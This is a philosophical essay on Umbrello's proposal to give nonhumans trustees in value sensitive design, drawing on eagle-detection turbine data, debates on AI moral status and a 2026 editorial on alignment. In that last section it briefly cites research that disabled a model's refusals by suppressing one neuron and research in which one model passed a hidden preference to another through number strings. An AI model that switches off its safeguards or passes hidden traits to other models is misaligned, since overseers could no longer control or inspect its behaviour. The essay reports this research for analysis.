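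They had already redone their own analysis with newer data and 66 turbines of the same model at each site. McClure and colleagues counted these eagle carcasses:

| | Four years before | About 16 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the World | 18 | 2 |
| Comparison site | 7 | 4 |

After allowing for carcasses that searchers missed, they estimated an 85% reduction, but now with a range from 12% to 100%. They accept that their original margin was too narrow. The system probably saves eagles, but nobody can say with much confidence how many, and the estimate depends heavily on four carcasses at the comparison site. The figures may also understate the benefit over having no protection, because human spotters had been stopping turbines at Top of the World since 2014.

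### How a trustee can fail

A trustee who means to speak for eagles may end up speaking for people who love them. Gifford notes that Cattle Hill's state permit requires an Eagle Mortality Offset Plan. An offset normally makes up for a death by helping the species elsewhere. That suits people who want eagles to survive as a species, but it does nothing for the eagle that died. A trustee who accepts an offset needs to know whether she represents individual eagles or the species.

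She may also lack evidence. Cattle Hill has two threatened kinds of eagle, and at first there were too few photographs of one, the white-bellied sea eagle, to train the software. Goldwind therefore had it treat any bird with a similar wingspan as an eagle, according to Rogers (2022), in *Assessment of effectiveness of the IdentiFlight® avian detection system*. Turbines then stopped for cormorants and black swans as well, but the sea eagle had some protection in the meantime. That seems the right way to handle ignorance when an unnecessary stop loses only a little power and a failure to stop can kill a rare bird.

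Evidence from the operator also needs checking. In mid-2025, RenewEconomy quoted a Goldwind manager as saying that no eagle had died at Cattle Hill for more than a year and a half. The outlet later added a correction because a compliance report showed that a turbine had killed a wedge-tailed eagle there in October 2024.

Finally, the trustee may have no power, because Umbrello gives her neither a vote nor a veto. If she is one of twenty stakeholders, she makes up 5% of the group, which is below the threshold of roughly 7 to 10% used in value dams and flows. She could not block anything on her own, even if she represented every eagle in Wyoming.

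The eagles at Cattle Hill have legal protection, which is stronger than a trustee's advice. Rogers explains that the Australian government made a collision-avoidance system a condition of the wind farm's approval because of the wedge-tailed eagle's conservation status and the number of eagles and nests around the site. The operator, Goldwind, must also report to the state regulator every year, and it publishes the review, which goes some way towards making the process explicit and public, as Umbrello wants. But Goldwind writes both the reviews and the assessment of whether the system works, and no independent person speaks for the eagles.

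The law that made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person also created an office, Te Pou Tupua, to act on its behalf. Two people hold the office together, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. The law therefore specifies who chooses the river's representatives, a question that Umbrello leaves open.

### Conflicts between species

Even a well-informed trustee with a vote will meet other trustees who disagree with her. Duerr and colleagues treat a stop for a raven as an error because the system's purpose is to protect eagles, but a trustee for the ravens would not. At Manzana, 298 of the mistaken stops were for targets that entered the space the blades sweep, compared with 13 of the stops for eagles. Some of those targets may not have been birds, but most of the mistaken stops were due to ravens. If ravens count as much as eagles, some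 of the stops counted as mistakes may have been among the system's most useful.

Deliberately extending protection to ravens would mean losing more power, since one winter survey in the deserts of southern California found more than 140 ravens for every golden eagle. Someone has to decide whether protecting them is worth that loss. At Cattle Hill, regulators base such decisions partly on conservation status, and the state permit requires both monitoring of eagle nests and a plan for hunting and culling.

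Umbrello offers no rule for such cases. He does not say why people should "perhaps" favour humans over the Zika virus, or when they definitely should. His body-oriented ethics makes an exception for self-preservation, but generating 1% more electricity hardly counts as that. Read strictly, his ethics seems to require turbines to stop for every bird and bat, and it may not allow anyone to build them at all.

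Contractualism, which he partly rejects, is more helpful here. A contractualist can compare the strongest objection each party has to a rule. An eagle may die if turbines keep turning when it approaches, whereas stopping them deprives each customer of only a very small amount of power. The eagle's trustee therefore has a much stronger objection, and so does the raven's as long as each customer's loss stays small. But the comparison fails when both sides could die. In the case of the rats and the seabird chicks on the island, each trustee could reasonably reject the rule the other proposes.

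## Whose values AI design should serve

Umbrello says little about AI in the 2021 article. His one AI example, lethal autonomous weapons, shows how a designer finds stakeholders. The stakeholders he lists are all human: soldiers, enemy combatants, civilians in the crossfire, and the weapon's designers, who share responsibility for it without being in the field. The example is part of his description of current VSD, before he argues for changing it, but he never goes back to add any others.

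Animals would be easy to add. A weapon that patrols farmland will come across goats, dogs and deer. A designer who follows ordinary VSD will probably see the goats as a farmer's livelihood or as a source of false alarms. A trustee for the animals would also ask whether the weapon should hold fire when a strike would kill a herd, and what its munitions leave in the soil. She might well refuse to help design the weapon at all, since Umbrello's body-oriented ethics also protects enemy soldiers.

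### Hens, chatbots and data centres

Umbrello doesn't apply his method to other AI systems, but his premises have fairly clear consequences for them. In a poultry barn, for example, software might control the feed, light and temperature. The farmer uses the software and shoppers buy the eggs, but the hens live with its decisions. If it learns to maximise egg production, the hens' welfare will affect its choices only to the extent that miserable hens lay fewer eggs. A trustee for the hens would ask the team to measure their welfare separately and give it its own weight.

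A general-purpose chatbot is harder because its makers can't foresee everything people will ask. One user might ask how to fit more pigs into a shed, and another might want the cheapest way to get rid of mice. A trustee can't review every conversation, so she could do more by working on the general rules for the chatbot's answers, such as whether it should mention that glue traps kill mice slowly when the user asked only about price. Some users would welcome this and others would find it preachy, so the team would have to weigh her advice against users' wishes.

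AI affects ecosystems because data centres use electricity, water and land, and their chips contain mined metals. Ordinary VSD already gives designers a reason to care about a river that supplies a town, but Umbrello would extend that care to a river that supplies nobody, since he wants specialists to look for harm to the environment "for the sake of the environment overall". Buying renewable power would probably not satisfy him. In a footnote, he calls sustainability discourse "quite egregious" for its association with renewable energy, and he mentions critics who think it merely sustains destructive practices. That seems too harsh, because a data centre that runs on wind power does less harm to the climate than one that runs on coal, even if the turbines kill some eagles.

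Whether the AI system is itself a stakeholder depends on which argument for including nonhumans a designer accepts:

- If existing equally means counting equally, the system counts, but so does the metal rack that holds the server.
- Under the body-oriented ethics, a robot might count. A chatbot has no obvious body to protect.
- If moral standing requires the ability to make agreements, as Carruthers holds, a chatbot has a better claim than an eagle, because it can discuss a principle and state an objection to it. It also has a better claim than a newborn baby, which is a good reason to distrust the criterion.
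- On De Jong's interest-based view, the system counts only if it can feel.

### Suffering without consciousness

Umbrello does not discuss the moral status of AI in the 2021 article, but he had done so two years earlier. Umbrello and Sorgner (2019), in *Nonconscious Cognitive Suffering*, suggest that an AI system might suffer without being conscious. They have in mind embodied AI, meaning systems with sensors, such as robots, that learn by acting in a physical environment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

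1. Much human cognition happens outside awareness. The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles calls this nonconscious cognition. In one experiment, many people who were counting the passes in a basketball video failed to notice a gorilla walk into the scene.
2. Machines can have this kind of cognition too, since it consists of interpreting information in a context and selecting a response.
3. Not all suffering is physical pain. Humiliated people suffer because they realise that others deny them the worth they see in themselves.
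4. That realisation belongs to cognition rather than to consciousness.
5. A sufficiently advanced machine might therefore suffer humiliation without being conscious.

In their example, a care robot gives a patient a prognosis and the patient ignores it. They suggest that this debases the robot's reason for existing, and that the robot might register it as a punishment.

The argument fails at the fourth step, or at least needs much more support there. A robot can record that a patient ignored it, much as a parking meter records that a driver's time has run out, but nobody supposes that the meter minds. Minding seems to be what consciousness adds. The gorilla experiment shows that people can overlook something in plain view, not that they can suffer without being aware of anything. Umbrello and Sorgner also point to signs of pain in fetuses from about 20 weeks, but they concede that fetuses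 without a brain show the same reactions, which suggests that the reactions are reflexes. The fetal example doesn't show unconscious suffering either, because a fetus that feels pain has some experience, and one that has only reflexes isn't suffering.

Umbrello and Sorgner call their idea "wholly speculative" and admit that they have no comprehensive way to recognise such suffering. They are more persuasive about the weakness of existing tests. In the mirror test, researchers look for self-awareness by checking whether an animal recognises its own reflection. Up to 35% of two-year-old children fail it. Dogs also fail, while some AI systems have passed it to some extent, so a designer who relied on the test could protect an AI system but overlook dogs.

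In *Artificial suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. If Umbrello and Sorgner were right that unconscious machines could suffer, this ban would be too narrow, because developers could still build such machines.

A trustee for an AI system would have far less evidence to work with than a trustee for eagles, who can count carcasses. The system's own statements about its feelings would be poor evidence, since it learned to talk from human writing. The trustee might also have a conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *Suffering Is Real. AI Consciousness Is Not* criticises an open letter about preventing the suffering of conscious AI. Conscium, a company that describes itself as an AI consciousness research organisation, hosted the letter. It also funded the accompanying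 statement of principles, which its co-founder helped write, and many of the signatories had direct ties to the company. The principles may still be sound, but a company whose business is AI consciousness should not choose the trustee.

Some developers worry about the opposite mistake. In *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, Umbrello (2026) summarises a 2026 paper by Bariach and colleagues at Microsoft AI on systems that merely seem conscious. They warn that users may become emotionally dependent on such systems and that there may be political pressure to give AI moral status. These risks come from how a system appears to people, whether or not it is conscious. Umbrello also cites a 2023 report by Butlin and eighteen co-authors, who concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems that met their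 indicators of consciousness. He does not mention his own 2019 argument.

Hens have a much stronger claim than chatbots to a design team's limited time, because the evidence that hens can suffer is much better. The team could reconsider chatbots if the evidence changed.

### Nonhumans in Umbrello's later design work

Two months before the ecological article appeared, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, adapted VSD to systems that learn. They imagine a tax office that trains a neural network to flag possibly fraudulent returns. Its designers can exclude ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The network may still learn an unintended bias that is hard to detect.

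Umbrello and van de Poel therefore propose three changes. Designers should adopt seven principles for socially beneficial AI, on matters such as privacy, fairness and explanation. They should aim to do some good as well as avoid harm, using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a guide. They should also keep monitoring a system after release and redesign it if its effects on values change.

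None of the seven principles mentions animals or ecosystems, and one is to handle meaning in a "human-friendly" way. Nonhumans are included mainly through the UN goals, two of which cover life below water and life on land. A designer who follows those goals has a reason to protect fish stocks and forests, though no goal deals with the welfare of farm animals. Monitoring after launch would still be useful to a trustee. The eagle-detection software at Manzana missed more eagles after a change that raised its overall accuracy, and a single check at launch could not have revealed that.

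Umbrello returned to stakeholders in his work on quantum technologies such as quantum computing and sensing. In *Communities of Quantum Technologies*, Umbrello, Seskir and Vermaas (2024) provide two lists of stakeholders as a starting point for people who use VSD. The lists cover organisations, including companies, government agencies, NGOs and trade bodies, but their definition of a stakeholder is much broader. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026) quotes it as "any individual, group, or entity" that has an interest in a technology, can influence it or is affected by it. A river affected by a chip factory fits this definition. An environmental NGO could act as the river's trustee, although the definition does not require anyone to appoint one.

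That definition is so broad that it counts almost everything as a stakeholder. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) offers a narrower test, on which a stakeholder is legitimate if the system has some moral or contractual obligation to it. In one of the paper's thought experiments, a designer has no moral duty to value the perspective of the owner of a for-profit prison. Hens would pass this test if people owe them anything, even without any power over the project. But the test can't settle whether people owe anything to hens or to a chatbot. A designer needs a moral theory for that, and Umbrello looked for a new one.

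### Lonergan and the good

Critics have long complained that VSD lacks moral commitments of its own. If designers only collect and balance values, they may favour those that suit their clients, such as efficiency or profit. In *From Subjectivity to Objectivity*, Umbrello (2023) responds by drawing on the philosophy of the Catholic theologian Bernard Lonergan.

Lonergan held that people reach objective knowledge by using their own minds well, not by trying to leave themselves out. They gather experience, try to understand it, and judge whether their understanding is correct, correcting their biases as they go. He thought people discover moral truths the same way. The process leads to what he called self-transcendence, in which a person sees past a narrow viewpoint and acts for the common good.

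The main consequence for value sensitive design is that designers would first work out what is good and then design for it. They now usually start by identifying the stakeholders and then try to balance their interests. Umbrello's example is medical equipment, whose designers would give the staff's autonomy and dignity the same weight as the patients' safety and well-being. He admits that designers would have to know Lonergan's philosophy and that the approach could force one ethical framework on a project.

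The change of order could help animals, which can't take part in a consultation. A team that had already concluded that suffering is bad would have a reason to consider the hens before anyone listed the stakeholders. Umbrello does not make this argument. He mentions the "animal turn" in 1980s ethics in his opening paragraph, but he goes on to discuss only the dignity and autonomy of people.

The 2023 article is also hard to reconcile with the reasoning of the ecological one. In 2021 Umbrello rejected the philosophical emphasis on reason as a leftover of anthropocentrism, and said that posthumanists could not accept a clear set of design rules. Two years later he based moral principles on human rationality and called for a firmer ethical framework. This need not exclude animals, since it may take a rational being to discover that pain is bad even if other beings feel pain too. But it does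 restore some of the emphasis on human reason that he had rejected.

He still cites the ecological article there, in a footnote, as one of the attempts to give VSD a principled basis. Animals also still appear in his writing. In 2024 he reviewed Luca Lo Sapio's book on cultivated meat in *Beyond the lab*, whose abstract lists animal welfare among the ethical concerns about conventional meat. But his main interest has moved. According to his 4TU profile, he now asks what machines can and cannot do to human knowing, judgment and dignity.

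### Genesis and human dignity

In *Human Dignity in the Digital Age*, Umbrello and O'Hara (2025) base their account of dignity on *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 Vatican declaration that distinguishes four kinds of dignity. The most basic, ontological dignity, belongs to every person for being human, and nobody can lose it. The others concern how people act, how society treats them and whether they feel their own worth. Umbrello and O'Hara apply this to online life. They object, for example, to algorithms that reduce people to data profiles for attention and money.

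They ground ontological dignity in Genesis 1:27, where God creates humans in his own image. In 2021 Umbrello had quoted the preceding verse, in which God proposes to make humans in his image and give them dominion over the animals. He treated that verse as a source of human domination and argued that Darwin had removed its support.

The two articles conflict, mostly in their premises. In the 2021 article, no kind of being ranks above another. In the 2025 article, Umbrello and O'Hara quote the Vatican on "the primacy of the human person". A Christian can accept evolution and still believe that humans bear God's image, but cannot accept that Darwin did away with humans' special standing.

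The articles need not conflict over how to treat a hen. Someone who puts humans first can still owe something to animals, just as a mother who puts her own children first still owes something to the neighbours' children. The phrase about the primacy of the human person comes from a letter by Pope Francis on the climate crisis. Umbrello and O'Hara also say that people exist in communion with God, with others and with "the created world", which could support duties to animals, but they don't develop the idea, and they ground moral obligations in "our shared humanity". A fuller account would have to explain what dominion permits, since Genesis joins it to the image of God in a single verse. Christians who read dominion as stewardship would probably readily accept a trustee for the eagles.

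The later view even helps with a problem the earlier one left open. If humans come first, designers have a reason to favour a patient over the Zika virus, though they still don't know whether to favour the rats or the seabirds.

Umbrello's 2019 and 2025 work differs more sharply on AI systems. In 2019, Umbrello and Sorgner understood dignity as not being humiliated, so a machine that could suffer humiliation could have a claim to it. They also criticised the old division between humans, who have dignity, and everything else. In 2025, Umbrello and O'Hara tied dignity to being human, so a machine cannot have it, however clever it becomes. They could still object to cruelty to a machine that felt pain, as they could to cruelty to a hen, but only on grounds other than human dignity.

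### When alignment works

Umbrello's July 2026 editorial is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values that people intend. He starts from *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical that Pope Leo XIV published in May 2026. Leo warns that making AI more moral will not suffice if only a handful of people decide what counts as moral. Umbrello turns this into an argument:

1. Every AI system carries some moral outlook, which shows in what it refuses, recommends, classifies and optimises.
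2. The people who control its training decide what that outlook is.
3. Unless the public debates the choice, the outlook of a small group becomes the default for everyone.
4. Alignment is therefore necessary but insufficient, even when it works perfectly.

The argument is plausible because a company could align a chatbot exactly with its own values without giving the public any say in them. Umbrello proposes public deliberation and value sensitive design as remedies.

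Umbrello's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites five papers from AI companies and their affiliates as support "from inside the engineering and safety community", but most of them describe technical problems or limits. Researchers at Apple found that reasoning models from 2025 failed on puzzles above a certain complexity. Other Apple researchers switched off a model's refusals by suppressing a single neuron. A third team showed that one model could transmit a preference for owls to another through strings of numbers alone. These findings may matter a great deal to engineers, but Umbrello says his critique differs from the claim that alignment fails technically. Solving all three problems would not answer that critique, so they give it little support.

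The most relevant of the five comes from Favaro and Clark of the Anthropic Institute. They report that by May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software. Umbrello infers that fewer and fewer people will shape what AI becomes. This inference bears on who decides, but the figure measures only who writes the code.

Opening the debate to the whole public would not ensure that the hens' interests count. Suppose that citizens deliberate carefully, hear from everyone who wants to speak, and agree that farm software should maximise output within the existing welfare rules. They would have met Umbrello's 2026 demand, because no small group chose the values, but not his 2021 demand, because nobody considered the hens for their own sake. He doesn't discuss this possibility, but trustees could take part in the deliberation as they would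 in a design team. His editorial cites Friedman and Hendry's book on VSD, which already counts other species as stakeholders.
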